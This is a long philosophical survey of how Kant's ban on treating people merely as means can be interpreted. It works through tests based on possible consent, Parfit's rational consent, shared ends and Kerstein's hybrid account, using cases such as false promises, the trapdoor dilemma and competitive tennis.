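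A defender can't escape this argument by objecting that it depends on what the drowning person wants, which O'Neill was trying to avoid. O'Neill ties the test to universal law, and Kant thought that nobody could will a universal law of never helping. It is better to limit the test to people the agent uses. *Between Consenting Adults* already provides another way to condemn the refusal to help. It distinguishes not being used from being treated as a person, and holds that making someone into a tool is only one way of failing to treat them as a person. Treating people as persons also requires us to take some share in promoting their ends, and someone who ignores a drowning stranger falls well short of that. Limiting the test weakens the maxim version very little, though a defender now needs a separate account of what it is to use someone.

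### The second assailant

The simplest form of the test is hard to defend whenever someone cannot refuse for reasons unrelated to the agent. For example, a passer-by who revives an unconscious jogger would fail it. One proposed amendment is to fail only agents who have themselves made consent impossible. The passer-by did not knock the jogger out, so he passes the amended test.

Kerstein shows in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this amendment leads to a much worse result. Suppose one person knocks a man out with a date rape drug, and another person, who knew nothing about the drug, then sexually assaults him. The second assailant did not make the victim unable to consent, so the amended test implies that he does not use the victim merely as a means, which hardly anyone could believe.

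Defenders can instead drop the amendment and look at the agent's maxim. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* distinguishes between patient-centred accounts, which depend on the condition of the person being used, and agent-centred accounts, which depend on the agent's maxim. It applies the distinction to another of Kerstein's examples, in which a passenger asks a cab driver to take him to the airport. Unknown to the passenger, someone has hypnotised the driver into believing that he can't turn down any request. On a patient-centred account, the passenger uses the driver merely as a means, which seems very harsh. On an agent-centred account, he arguably does not, provided he would look for another cab if the driver protested. The paper holds that O'Neill and Korsgaard both intended the agent-centred kind.

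The second assailant fails an agent-centred test because his plan depends on his victim's helplessness. Korsgaard rules out acts that depend on the other person's powerlessness, and she doesn't limit this to agents who caused it. A well-meaning rescuer, by contrast, would stop if the jogger woke up and told him to. The amendment therefore seems to have been both mistaken and unnecessary for defenders of possible consent.

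This reply makes the test easier to pass for people who fool themselves. Consider a man who sincerely but stupidly believes that a barely conscious woman is willing to have sex with him. As he understands his plan, it doesn't depend on her helplessness, so he may pass an agent-centred test. A defender would have to say that he wrongs her in some other way, perhaps by not finding out, or that a maxim of leaving room for refusal includes making sure the other person can refuse.

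### Two well-meant lies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes two lies that the test seems wrong to forbid. In the first, you are planning a surprise birthday party for your wife, and you lie to your sister-in-law about where you will be that afternoon so that she will calm your wife's suspicions. She could not keep the secret if you told her the truth. In the second, which comes from Parfit, a woman has witnessed a crime, and the criminal, Brown, will kill her unless he believes a certain lie. You tell her the lie, and she repeats it to Brown in good faith. She could not have lied to him convincingly if you had told her the plan.

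You deceived both women to use them, and neither had a chance to refuse. The amended test doesn't help, because you took that chance away. Some people are willing to accept that you treat your sister-in-law merely as a means. This is much harder to accept about the witness, because you saved her life.

O'Neill can reply that neither lie is part of your fundamental maxim, which is to please your wife in one case and to save an innocent person in the other. She says that friendly jokes and surprises "do not count as deceptions", although the same conduct could be fraudulent or seriously disrespectful if it came from a different maxim. Kahn similarly defends people who use force to protect themselves, arguing that using force is not their fundamental maxim and that the freedom to defend oneself may be among the conditions that make consent possible.

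Kahn admits that some readers may find this reply sophistical, and they have a point. A false promiser could say that his fundamental maxim is to feed his children, and that the lie is only a superficial detail. O'Neill needs a reason to treat his lie as fundamental and yours as superficial. One possible reason is that he gets money that the lender has a right to control, whereas your sister-in-law loses only an accurate belief about your afternoon. But the verdict would then depend largely on an account of people's rights, when the possible consent test was supposed to settle it.

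Korsgaard gives a different kind of reply in discussing Kant's essay arguing that one may not lie even to a murderer who comes to the door looking for one's friend. She agrees with Kant that the Formula of Humanity rules out this lie. But she treats the formula as an ideal for a world in which people behave well, and thinks that we may depart from it when living up to it would make us tools of evil. We must still obey the Formula of Universal Law, Kant's rule that we may act only on maxims that we could will as universal laws. The lie satisfies this rule because the murderer assumes that you don't know he is a murderer, so he would believe you even if everyone lied to murderers.

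This argument might permit a lie to Brown, but the witness has not tried to deceive or coerce anyone. Korsgaard's permission to lie depends on the other person's methods, not on how wicked their purpose is. She concludes that one may lie even to a philanthropist who pretends to be conducting a survey to find people who deserve his money. To cover the witness, a defender would have to say that evil circumstances, and not only a person's own bad conduct, can justify departing from the ideal. That is a natural extension, since Korsgaard thinks suicide might be justifiable in circumstances of very great natural or moral evil. She also holds that it makes sense to regret such departures even when they are right, which fits the case of someone who has had to lie to an innocent woman.

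On this view, though, you do treat the witness merely as a means, and you are right to do so. Pallikkathayil objects that the Formula of Humanity then loses its status as a principle of practical reason. Kahn answers that ideals are useful even when they don't apply under all conditions. That may be true, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped that a better account of "merely as a means" would let them keep Kant's claim that we must never treat people that way. The reply also doesn't help with the birthday party, where nobody is doing anything evil. Korsgaard would probably have to say that the lie to your sister-in-law is a small wrong, like tidying up an anecdote.

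The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that both lies may seem innocent because the two women could share your ends. The witness also has an obvious reason to welcome the lie, since it keeps her alive. If you could have asked her without ruining the plan, her refusal would have been very odd. But the possible consent test depends on whether she had the chance to refuse, not on whether she would have had a reason to.

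## Rational consent, or whether the person would have reason to agree

A lie that saves someone's life seems innocent because she would have every reason to agree to it. Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, builds a test of consent on this idea. He imagines that you ask him whether a man called Grey committed a murder. Grey did, but if you knew, you could not hide it from Grey, who would kill you to protect himself, so Parfit lies to you. He can't get your agreement first, because explaining the lie would reveal the truth. He calls this a "merely technical problem". If people could erase particular memories at will, he could explain the plan, and you would agree to it and then forget the conversation. It would be absurd to condemn the lie only because human memory doesn't work like that.

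Parfit also thinks we often rightly give people no say in what we do. I may marry the person you love, or take the last life jacket just before you reach it. In a case he calls Earthquake, collapsing wreckage has trapped you and a stranger named Black, and rescuers have time to save either Black's life or your leg. They may save Black without asking you, and even if you object. They couldn't let both of you decide, since you and Black might disagree. If everyone affected by an act had to have the power to stop it, the rescuers would be acting wrongly whatever they did.

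If the possible consent test covers only people the agent uses, this argument does not refute it, because the rescuers don't use you or your leg. Parfit's own principle is about how we treat people in general, so it also applies to people we harm or neglect without using them.

### Parfit's consent principle

Under this principle, it is wrong to treat people in any way to which they could not rationally consent. Parfit restated it in the first volume of *On What Matters* (2011), where the test is whether people would have "sufficient reasons to consent in the act-affecting sense".

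Rational consent depends on the reasons a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. A doctor who knows that walnuts would kill you should tell you that you have a reason to avoid them, even though you didn't know they were dangerous. Similarly, the victim of a false promise to repay a loan has a strong reason to refuse it, although he is happy to hand over the money.

We must also suppose that the person's choice is "act-affecting", meaning that it would settle whether the act is done. *The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* (2010) explains that someone may have reasons to *say* yes that have nothing to do with the merits of the act. A mugger's victim has an excellent reason to say yes, because the mugger will hurt her if she says no. But if she could decide what he does, she would have no good reason to let him take her money.

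Reasons are sufficient if other reasons do not outweigh them. A person can have sufficient reasons for each of two incompatible choices, and Parfit thinks this is common because there are often no precise truths about how strong different reasons are. So an act can pass the test even if the person could just as reasonably refuse consent, and it fails only if they would have decisive reasons to refuse.

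The principle only forbids acts, so an act that passes may still be wrong on other grounds. An act may also fail even though the person has agreed to it. Parfit admits that this can look paternalistic when nobody else is involved, since we may think that a person should get what she chooses even if her choice is irrational.

Fahmy, in *Never Merely as a Means*, finds the word "consent" somewhat misleading. People can normally give or withhold consent at their own discretion, for a bad reason or for none. Nobody can withhold *rational* consent in this way, because it depends only on what reasons there are. A defender could drop the word and speak of what people have reason to accept. This would leave the substance of the test unchanged but remove some of its appeal, much of which comes from the thought that people should decide for themselves what happens to them.

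### Partial and impartial reasons

What the principle forbids depends on what reasons people have. On one common view, people have reason to do only what is good for them, and on another, only what would achieve their aims or satisfy their desires. The principle would fail on either view. In Earthquake, you would be worse off if the rescuers saved Black, so you could not rationally consent to that. Black could not rationally consent to the alternative, so whatever the rescuers did would again be wrong.

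Parfit believes instead that reasons come from facts about what is worth wanting or doing. In an example from the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, an adult could remove a splinter from a child's hand. On a desire-based view, he has a reason to remove it because he wants her not to be in pain. On Parfit's view, her pain would give him a reason even if he didn't care about it. Everyone has *partial* reasons to be especially concerned about their own life and well-being, and *impartial* reasons to be concerned about everyone's. When the two conflict, Parfit thinks, we often have sufficient reason to act on either.

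The rational consent test gives the right answer in Earthquake. You could rationally choose to keep your leg, but you could also rationally let the rescuers save Black, since dying is much worse than losing a leg. If Black is young and can expect a good life, she could not rationally choose to die so that you could keep your leg. Saving her is therefore the only act to which you could both rationally consent. This is an advantage over the tests of actual and possible consent, which offer no way to choose between people whose wishes conflict.

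Partial reasons protect a person only when they are so strong that agreeing would be irrational, as they are for Black. Weaker ones can make it rational to refuse, but they don't block the rescue if it would also have been rational to agree. Ronald Green's test leaves partial reasons out. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that I use people as a "means only" when I do so in ways "they could not also impartially accept". Some might say that a healthy man could impartially accept losing his life so that five others could live. Parfit would grant that this man has a good reason to refuse, but that reason might not protect him.

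Actual refusal seems to matter much more in other cases. A rapist might claim that his victim could have rationally consented to sex with him. Parfit answers that she could not have rationally consented to sex *without her actual consent*. But if nobody could ever rationally consent to being treated against their will, the principle would forbid every act to which someone objects, including the rescue of Black.

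Parfit therefore revises the principle to say that it is wrong to treat people in any way to which they could not rationally have given irrevocable consent in advance. Before anaesthetics existed, patients could rationally give such consent to painful surgery, knowing that the pain would distort their judgement. You could also rationally tell the rescuers to save Black even if you later changed your mind, because changing your mind would not make losing the leg much worse. Hardly anyone could rationally give such consent to sex, because whether a person is willing at the time changes the nature of the act.

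### The trapdoor

Parfit applies the principle to three cases in which someone can save five strangers, but a sixth, White, would then die. All six are about the same age, and none is to blame for the danger.

- Lifeboat: White is on one rock and the five are on another. The tide is rising, and the rescuers can reach only one of the rocks.
- Tunnel: a runaway train is heading for the five. A bystander can switch it into another tunnel, where it will kill White.
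- Bridge: the train is heading for the five, and White is standing on a trapdoor above the track. A bystander can open it by remote control, so that she falls in front of the train and sets off its automatic brake. The train will kill her.

Most people who consider these cases think it is permissible to save the five in Lifeboat and Tunnel but wrong in Bridge, where the bystander would kill White as a means of stopping the train.

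Parfit's principle doesn't support this distinction. If White could decide where the lifeboat goes, she could rationally save herself, but she could also rationally save the five, so she has sufficient reason to consent to the rescuers' leaving her. In Tunnel, she would die differently, but Parfit thinks this would be no worse for her. If she could rationally switch the train towards herself, she could rationally consent to someone else's doing it. In Bridge, she could rationally jump, and Parfit sees no reason for her to care whether her death is a side effect of saving the five or the means of saving them. So she could rationally consent to being dropped. She also has sufficient reason to refuse, but the act passes the test even if she tells the bystander to stop.

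A critic might reply that White does have a reason to care how she dies. She might be willing to die for the five and still object to a stranger using her body as a brake. Parfit already accepts that a person's unwillingness can change the nature of a sexual act, and one could say the same of killing. But this probably doesn't save the common view. An extra reason to refuse would make agreement irrational only if it outweighed several people's lives, and it is hard to believe that how she dies matters that much to White.

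The size of the losses matters greatly. If dropping White would save only a stranger's leg, she could not rationally agree to it, any more than Black could, so the test would forbid the act. If it would save a million people, she would have far stronger reasons to agree than if it would save five.

The principle runs into difficulty when saving one person means letting one other die. Suppose the lifeboat can save either White or a single stranger. The rescuers surely do nothing wrong whichever of them they save, but the principle condemns both choices unless each person could rationally consent to the rescue of the other. A defender therefore has to say that it can be rational to give up one's life for one stranger. Parfit thinks that Lifeboat and Bridge are not relevantly different from White's point of view, so she could then also rationally consent to being dropped to save one person.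 The principle would then permit a bystander to kill one person to save one other, which almost nobody accepts. The defender might say instead that the two people on the rocks could rationally consent only to a coin toss, but then White could presumably also consent to a coin toss to decide whether she is dropped through the trapdoor.

A further difficulty arises when the train threatens five people. Leaving them to die is also a way of treating them, just as leaving Black to die would have been in Earthquake. Each of the five has decisive reasons to refuse, because he and four others would die so that one person could be spared. Parfit claims only that his principle *permits* the bystander to open the trapdoor, but by his reasoning in Earthquake, it seems to *require* this.

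A defender could answer that if killing White is wrong, this gives the five a good enough reason to accept their deaths. That may be true, but then we must know whether killing White is wrong before we can apply the principle.

This reply also invites the complaint that the principle is superfluous. *The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* discusses the objection that what matters morally is the facts that give people reasons to refuse certain acts, rather than that they could not rationally consent to them. Torture, for example, is wrong because it is agonising, and the victim's decisive reason to refuse it seems to add nothing. In *On What Matters*, Parfit maintains that the principle does more than reliably pick out wrong acts. Earthquake gives him some support. Your injury gives you a strong reason to refuse, but it doesn't make the rescue of Black wrong, and to see why not we have to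 consider what both of you could accept. In Bridge, this comparison either gives a verdict most people reject or depends on a moral judgement we have already made.

### Parfit on using people merely as means

Even if White could rationally consent to being dropped, the bystander might still be using her merely as a means. Parfit treats this as a separate question about the bystander's attitudes and policies. He compares two scientists who experiment on animals. One causes whatever pain will produce the best data. The other uses only painless methods, although she knows they are less effective. Both use their animals, but only the first treats them merely as means, because the second cares about the animals and limits what she will do to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a later definition by Parfit, in which a person treated merely as a means is someone "whose well-being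 and moral claims we ignore".

An agent can observe a moral limit on how it treats someone and still act wrongly. Parfit's mother once met bandits on a Chinese river whose moral principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property. They let her choose which to give up, her engagement ring or her wedding ring. On Parfit's account, they did not treat her merely as a means, even if they were wrong to rob her.

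Nozick thought that harming someone as a means, without her consent, was enough to treat her merely as a means. Parfit replies with a case in which a faulty machine is about to kill you. You can save your life by causing a woman named Blue to lose a finger, but you will be paralysed unless you cause her to lose a second. You believe that only saving a life could justify such an injury, so you stop at one finger and accept the paralysis. Parfit thinks you are clearly not treating Blue merely as a means, since someone who did would have taken both fingers. Your attitude to her is the same if the threat of paralysis disappears before you act, because you would still have accepted paralysis for her sake.

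By the same reasoning, a bystander who would have thrown himself in front of the train to spare White, had he been able to, does not treat her merely as a means when he drops her, but a callous bystander who presses the same button does. White's reasons for and against being dropped are the same in both cases, so her rational consent can't distinguish them.

Parfit does not conclude that it is right to drop White. He says that the common view that it is wrong may be justified, but not by his consent principle or the mere-means prohibition. He restricts the prohibition to attitudes, partly because a gangster who regards a coffee seller as a mere tool does nothing wrong by paying for his coffee. He judges harmful acts by another rule, that we may not harm people without their consent unless doing so is the only way to achieve some good aim and the harm is not too great in proportion to that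 aim. He leaves open whether White's death would be too great a harm.

Philosophers who use rational consent to define "merely as a means" therefore combine two ideas that Parfit keeps apart. *The Prohibition of instrumentalization* rejects his account and proposes that we use a person merely as a means if she has no reason to consent to this use. If "no reason" means none at all, the test is very easy to pass, because even White has *some* reason to die to save a stranger's leg: it would be good for the stranger to keep it. If it means no sufficient reason, the test is more plausible, but its verdict on the trapdoor again depends on what counts as a reason.

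### Consent and rational nature

Papadaki (2016), in *Treating Others Merely as Means*, is among the Kantians who think rational consent is the right test but do not explain it by weighing gains and losses. As Kleingeld summarises the account, it rests on an end that all agents are "rationally compelled to have", that of respecting humanity. On this view, we do not use someone merely as a means if he *ought* to consent to the use. He cannot rationally consent to anything that conflicts with respect for humanity, however many people it would benefit.

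Blöser holds that we use people merely as means if they could not consent as rational beings, that is, on the basis of what she calls their "intellectual selves". In her view, consent changes what others may do when it expresses the person's rational nature. If a man agrees or refuses only because of ends he happens to desire, his answer does not express his humanity, and the Formula of Humanity does not protect it.

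These accounts can give a different verdict on the trapdoor. For Parfit, it is enough that White *could* rationally agree. Papadaki's condition clears the bystander only if White *ought* to agree, and few people think she has a duty to jump. The number of people on the track also matters less, because if dropping White conflicts with respect for her humanity, it does so whether the bystander saves one person or five.

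The account is harder to apply to uses that a person may accept or refuse, such as carrying a stranger's suitcase. The person has no duty to agree, but agreeing wouldn't conflict with respect for humanity. If an agent could use people in any way that they might permissibly accept, she could take a great deal from them without asking. But if she could use them only when they had a duty to agree, she could not ask someone to carry her suitcase. A plausible version of the account must therefore require actual consent in these cases.

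Parfit and the Kantians differ more over Kleingeld's genocidal dictator. If the dictator's experiments really would save enough people, the act-utilitarian has sufficient reason to consent to them, and on Parfit's view of reasons, so do the victims who beg her to stop. The consent principle might then permit the experiments on all of them, although Parfit could still condemn the experiments on other grounds. Blöser, by contrast, can condemn the use of even willing subjects, since her account allows her to say that no one could agree to such treatment as a rational being.

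Her account can also be more permissive than an actual consent test, because it does not protect a refusal that goes against the person's duty. Kleingeld objects that it would allow us to take money from a miser for a good cause, and that the duty not to steal would then no longer be strict.

Kleingeld also questions Blöser's claim that someone's "phenomenal self" (the person as he appears) may consent while his "noumenal self" (the person as he is in himself) disagrees. She points out that the first is the *appearance* of the second, and that Kant doesn't describe them as two selves with different opinions.

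This objection affects Blöser's vocabulary more than her main idea. She could simply say that people sometimes agree to things that conflict with principles reason commits them to. But an agent would then have to work out what those principles require before judging whether someone could consent, and people who disagree about what respect for humanity demands will disagree about that too. *Never Merely as a Means* accepts that any account of using people merely as means must rely on other moral claims in this way. That may be right, but it makes rational consent less useful for discovering our duties.

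### Does "cannot possibly agree" mean "cannot rationally agree"?

Parfit offers his principle as a reading of Kant's remark that the lender "cannot possibly agree" to a false promise. People who say "I cannot possibly consent to that proposal" usually know what the proposal is and are free to accept it. They mean they have decisive reasons not to. Parfit thinks Kant meant the same.

He concedes that the example counts against him somewhat, since the lender's most obvious problem is not knowing what is going on. But he points out that Kant then gives attacks on freedom and property as clearer examples, and that people usually know when someone is robbing or coercing them. This is weak evidence, because on Korsgaard's reading a victim who knows what is happening but can't stop it is still unable to agree.

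Parfit's other argument concerns Kant's requirement that people must be able to "contain in themselves" the end of the action. If Kant wanted us to let other people choose how we treat them, Parfit says, he would have had no reason to add that they must be able to share our ends. Korsgaard answers this argument too, saying that a person cannot share the agent's end if the agent has prevented her from choosing whether to contribute to it.

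Kleingeld's point that people who cannot consent do not consent applies here too, so Kant's phrase doesn't favor the rational consent reading over others. Defenders of that reading also have to explain why Kant so often insists on actual agreement. An employer who only needed to know that a servant had sufficient reason to accept the job would not need a contract.

The Kantian versions have somewhat better support than Parfit's. Kant says in the same passage that others must be able to contain the end of the action because they are *rational beings*. He doesn't mention their well-being or the size of anyone's loss. This fits an account based on rational nature, but it doesn't show that a person's actual answer doesn't matter.

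Parfit's reading has particular trouble with Kant's statement that the borrower sees "at once" that he wants to use the lender merely as a means. Suppose the borrower is starving and the lender is rich. To find out whether the lender could rationally consent, the borrower would apparently have to compare his hunger with the lender's loss. Parfit can answer that the lender might rationally give him the money but could not rationally agree to be tricked out of it. But Parfit thinks the lie about Grey is innocent precisely because people can rationally agree to be deceived when enough is at stake, and a man who will starve without the loan could say that enough is at stake for him too. Kant's borrower, however, knows that he is doing wrong without comparing the stakes.

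## Shared ends, or whether the person could adopt the agent's purpose

The shared ends test offers a simple explanation of how Kant's borrower can tell that he is doing wrong without comparing his need with the lender's loss. He only has to notice that he wants to keep the money and that the lender wants it back. The lender therefore cannot adopt the borrower's end, which is how defenders of the test understand Kant's remark that the lender cannot "contain the end" of the action.

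According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people share an end if both are trying to bring it about, or have chosen to try. The test concerns only the agent's proximate end, since otherwise it would excuse nearly everyone. A surgeon who kills a healthy man for his organs wants to save her other patients, and he may want them to live too. But her proximate end is to get his heart and lungs, which he does not share.

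The false promiser's proximate end is hard to identify. He is usually said to want the money without ever paying it back. But Kant describes a man in need who knows he will not be *able* to repay, and such a man might regret this. If he aims only to have the money now, and merely foresees that the lender will never get it back, then an honest lender could share his end and he would pass the test. A defender of the test can reply that he knows he is asking for money he will never return, so money he will never return is what he is trying to get. That seems fair, but it shows how much the test depends on how we describe the end.

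### Ends that are logically impossible to share

"Cannot share" could mean that sharing the end would involve a contradiction. On this interpretation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds in Thomas Hill's work, the lender can't share the borrower's end because people who lend money believe that they will get it back. If the lender also aimed never to get it back, he would be giving the money away rather than lending it.

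This test is too weak because very unlikely things are still logically possible. Suppose a loiterer threatens a passer-by with a gun to get $100. She happens to be looking for this man to give him $100, but she doesn't recognise him and hands over the money because of the gun. She shares his end of getting $100 from her, so sharing it is logically possible, and the test therefore doesn't condemn an ordinary mugging.

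Even the false promise may pass the shared-ends test. A lender might believe that the borrower will repay him but hope that she defaults, because that would ruin her reputation. He seems to make a real loan while sharing her end of never repaying it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papadaki replies that a real lender must also want and hope to be repaid. One could also reply that sharing an end means trying to bring it about, and this lender only hopes for a default.

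Either reply may save Kant's example, but neither helps with the loiterer. His threat is a means and not part of his end, since he would presumably have been delighted if the passer-by had walked up and given him the $100. A defender would therefore be wrong to include the threat in his end and say that he wants to get the money *by force*, which nobody can willingly help him do. Sharing another person's end is rarely logically impossible, so a test that requires this impossibility would not protect most of the people whom others use badly.

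### Being prevented from choosing

Korsgaard reads "cannot" differently. On her view, people can't share an agent's end if the agent's way of acting prevents them from choosing whether to contribute to it. This handles the case of the loiterer, because although the passer-by may want him to have $100, he points a gun at her, so she can't choose whether to give it to him.

Korsgaard connects this with Kant's view that a good end must be one every reasonable person could desire. If the people who contribute to an end are not in a position to choose it, it can't be good as the end of that action. She compares this to voting, and says that everyone, especially everyone who contributes, gets to vote on a good end. A man who tricks his friends into paying for a hospital does something wrong even if they would all have gladly paid, because he denies them their vote.

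On this reading, the shared ends test is very close to the possible consent test, because force and deception usually deprive people of the chance both to choose an end and to refuse an act. The tests differ in the case of Korsgaard's lender who sees through a false promise, because she shares the borrower's end but can't assent to the way he pursues it.

Kerstein objects to this reading with a case in which some young men are hiking in the Rocky Mountains for the first time. Late in the afternoon, they have no water and aren't sure of the way down. They spot a man they saw earlier parking his car in the area below, and they follow him to safety. They could tell him what they are doing, but they are embarrassed to depend on him, so they make sure he never notices them. They have used his knowledge of the mountain and prevented him from choosing whether to help. On Korsgaard's reading, he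 can't share their end, so they have used him merely as a means and acted wrongly. Many people would say the hikers were at worst a little silly.

Papadaki proposes adding a condition that the person must also have a *right* not to be prevented from making the choice. The lender has a right to decide what happens to his money. The man on the mountain probably has no right to decide who may find the way down by watching him, and if he doesn't, the hikers do not treat him merely as a means under this amendment.

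With this amendment, we need an account of people's rights before we can apply the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Korsgaard and Kant may not have intended this, though Kant mentions attacks on people's rights just after the false promise. The amendment also gives the idea of sharing an end a smaller role, because anyone who accepts the amendment could condemn the false promise by pointing to the lender's right over his money.

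The amendment does make the idea of sharing an end less necessary, because anyone who accepts the amendment could condemn the false promise by pointing to the lender's right over his money.

### Ends that defeat each other

Kerstein also develops a reading on which the lender can't share the borrower's end because doing so would be irrational. This reading relies on a principle of Kant's that Hill calls the hypothetical imperative, which says that if you will an end, you must either will the necessary means in your power or give up the end. Suppose you have decided to buy a house now and need your savings for the down payment. If you also decide to give those savings to your niece, you violate the principle, because you still will the end but plan to give away the means to it. You can fix this by keeping the money or by giving up the house.

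The lender is in a similar position. He wants to pay his rent, buy groceries or simply get his money back, and for any of these he needs the borrower to repay him. If he also willed that the borrower should never repay, he would be willing the defeat of his own plans. He could escape the contradiction by giving up those plans, so the test has to take account of whether he would. On this reading, a person cannot share an agent's end if:

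1. the person has an end that they could not pursue together with the agent's end without violating the hypothetical imperative, and
2. they would be unwilling to give up their own end, even if they knew the likely effects of the agent's success.

Kerstein applies this to a doctor who plans to take a healthy patient's heart and lungs. The patient wants to attend his daughter's wedding, which he can't do if the doctor succeeds. If he would not give up the wedding even knowing that his death would save other people, he can't share the doctor's end, and the doctor would be using him merely as a means.

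This gives the test an advantage over Parfit's version of rational consent, which doesn't forbid dropping White through the trapdoor to save five strangers. The shared-ends test forbids it if she has plans for her life and would not give them up. The number of people on the track matters only if it would change her mind.

But the test now depends heavily on what the person happens to want. If White is so selfless that she would give up everything once she knew about the five, a bystander who drops her without a word passes the test. Korsgaard tried to avoid this dependence on people's wants. A defender can rightly reply that White's own commitments matter more than what an ideally reasonable person would accept, but that is also a reason to ask her.

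The test also depends on the agent's end and not on how the agent pursues it. Suppose a man finds an injured child and points a gun at a stranger to make her call an ambulance. She would have called one gladly. She can share his proximate end of getting an ambulance, since it conflicts with nothing she wants, even though he has forced her to serve it at gunpoint.

### Fair competition

The test's best-known difficulty is that it seems to condemn people who compete fairly. Suppose two tennis players, Ana and Beth, both want to be the top player of the year, and there can't be a tie. Ana uses Beth because she can't win the title without someone to beat. Ana's proximate end is to become top player. Beth can't pursue that end along with her own, since that would mean willing her own defeat, and she has no intention of giving up her ambition for Ana's sake. So, by this test, Ana is using Beth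 merely as a means, even if she follows every rule.

The same problem arises in commerce. A buyer wants to pay as little as possible for a car, and the seller wants to get as much as possible. Neither can adopt the other's end without working against their own. If the tennis players fail the test, haggling probably fails it too, along with much of the ordinary commerce that Kant plainly allowed.

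The players probably do share the end of holding a fair match and finding out who is better, but Ana is also playing to win. If she may leave that out when describing her end, a false promiser could likewise say that he and the lender share the end of completing a transaction.

A more promising answer is that Beth freely entered the competition, knowing that her opponents would try to beat her. That is surely why most people see nothing wrong with what Ana does. But this answer depends on Beth's consent, not on whether she can share Ana's end.

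### Kerstein's hybrid account

Kerstein (2009), in an article also called *Treating Others Merely as Means*, set out to reconstruct the prohibition so that it would not condemn tennis players. The article offers only a sufficient condition, so anyone who meets it is using another person merely as a means, but someone who doesn't meet it may still be doing so. Kerstein intended the condition to be Kantian, though not necessarily one that Kant held.

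Kerstein's hybrid account combines the shared ends test with the possible consent test. Roughly, an agent uses another person merely as a means if that person can neither consent to the use nor share the agent's proximate end. Kerstein understands possible consent as O'Neill does, and a person can't share the end if doing so would be irrational in the way just described.

Ana passes because Beth could have stayed at home. The surprise party and the lie that saves the witness also pass, although neither woman had a chance to refuse, because both could share the ends for which you deceived them. The false promiser and the mugger still fail because their victims had no chance to refuse and could not share their ends.

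The combination also helps with two cases that were problems for possible consent. An unconscious jogger can't refuse resuscitation, but she can share the end of staying alive. This matters to Kerstein because his definition of use implies that the rescuer uses her. The man drugged by someone other than his assailant can't refuse a sexual assault either, but the assailant's end conflicts with ends the man would not give up. The account therefore condemns the assailant but not the rescuer, regardless of who made the victim unconscious.

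Requiring both failures makes the account narrow. It doesn't condemn a man who forces a stranger to call an ambulance, or a bystander who drops a selfless White through the trapdoor, because in each case the victim could share the agent's end. Kerstein can reply that a sufficient condition was never meant to cover every case. But the stranger was forced and White was killed without having a say, and the account doesn't settle whether they were used merely as means.

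Papadaki, replying to Kerstein, doubts that the tests needed this repair. She discusses a version that he calls the "reinforced hybrid account" and argues that the shared ends and possible consent tests are not vulnerable to his criticisms. If we accept her amendment and ask whether the agent had a right to leave someone without a choice, many of the awkward examples no longer count against the tests, and there is less need to combine them.

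The disagreement is partly about whether a test should use moral ideas such as rights. Kerstein tries to avoid them, which makes the test's verdicts easier to work out, since people who disagree about rights can still agree that Beth can't share Ana's end. A review of Kerstein's book *How to Treat Persons* (2013) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this is foreign to Kantian ethics, where principles need moral content if people are to apply them intelligently. The reviewer also complains that some of Kerstein's principles take several sentences to state and are too cumbersome to use when deciding what to do. The reviewer suggests treating his conditions as things a conscientious person should notice, none of which settles the matter. That fits the tennis match rather well, since it is worth noticing both that your opponent can't want what you want and that she chose to play.

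### Is containing an end the same as agreeing?

Kant writes that the lender cannot agree to the borrower's way of acting "and so himself contain the end". Kahn, in *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, takes this to mean that anyone who can't agree also can't contain the end. This leaves open whether everyone who can agree can also contain the end, so the two conditions may be different.

Kahn finds a further difference in Kant's next remarks, where Kant says that we value people as ends only if we value them as beings who must be able to contain the end of the same action. On Kahn's reading, an action that meets this condition satisfies the whole Formula of Humanity. But more actions violate the whole formula than violate the mere-means prohibition, so this condition can't define the prohibition. If anything in the passage defines it, it must be the idea of agreement.

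This would be a problem for the shared ends test, but a defender can limit the test to people the agent uses. Being able to share an agent's end is also probably not enough to be treated as an end. An employer who pays fair wages but sneers at her staff wants them to do their work. They can share that end, but she hardly treats them as ends in themselves. So if Kahn is right about the passage, Kant must mean more by "containing" an end than any of the readings above allows.

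Kahn then argues that the passage is not about consent either. The German verb usually translated as "agree" is *einstimmen*, and Kahn thinks "align" or "attune" would be more accurate. He collects twenty passages in which Kant uses the word or its relatives. In many of them "consent" makes little sense, as when Kant writes of bringing nature into harmony with freedom. Kahn concludes that we have to judge directly whether a particular action uses someone merely as a means, without relying on a condition about consent or anything else.

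If *einstimmen* means being in harmony, however, the passage seems to support the shared ends test. Two people's purposes can be in or out of harmony whether or not anyone has agreed to anything, and Kant's next sentence describes the false promise as a "conflict with the principle of other humans", which is a more natural description of clashing purposes than of missing consent. But one of Kahn's twenty passages concerns a law to which an entire people could not possibly give its *Einstimmung*. That passage has much the same form as the remark about the lender, and Kahn concedes that "consent" fits it, so the vocabulary is compatible with both readings.

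### Sharing ends in sexual ethics

Some recent writers on sexual ethics use the idea of shared ends to explain what consent leaves out. In *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, Rees and Ichikawa agree that predatory relationships between people of very unequal power, such as professors and students, are wrong, but they deny that the sex is always nonconsensual. If they are right, something other than a lack of consent must make some of these relationships wrong.

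*Beyond Consent* (2023) looks for the explanation in Kant's account of marriage. It argues that Kant's worry about sex was that people use each other as *things*, which is different from using each other merely as means. When I hire a builder, I get a right to some of his skill and time, but his body remains under his control. In sex, Kant thought, each person makes direct use of the other's body. Consent can't remove this problem, because a person who consents has only agreed to be used as a thing.

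Kant's remedy was lifelong marriage, in which each partner takes on the other's ends. *Beyond Consent* also relies on shared ends, but argues that people can share them without marriage, even within a single sexual encounter. The paper contrasts this with a contract between a homeowner and a builder, who need to know about wages, materials and a completion date but can otherwise ignore what the other wants. People who share ends have to find out what the other wants, treat it as a reason for action and change their own aims to fit. The paper's everyday example is friends who wanted to meet during the COVID-19 pandemic. They discussed what each of them wanted and what risks they would accept, then worked out a plan, rather than just asking "can I take my mask off?"

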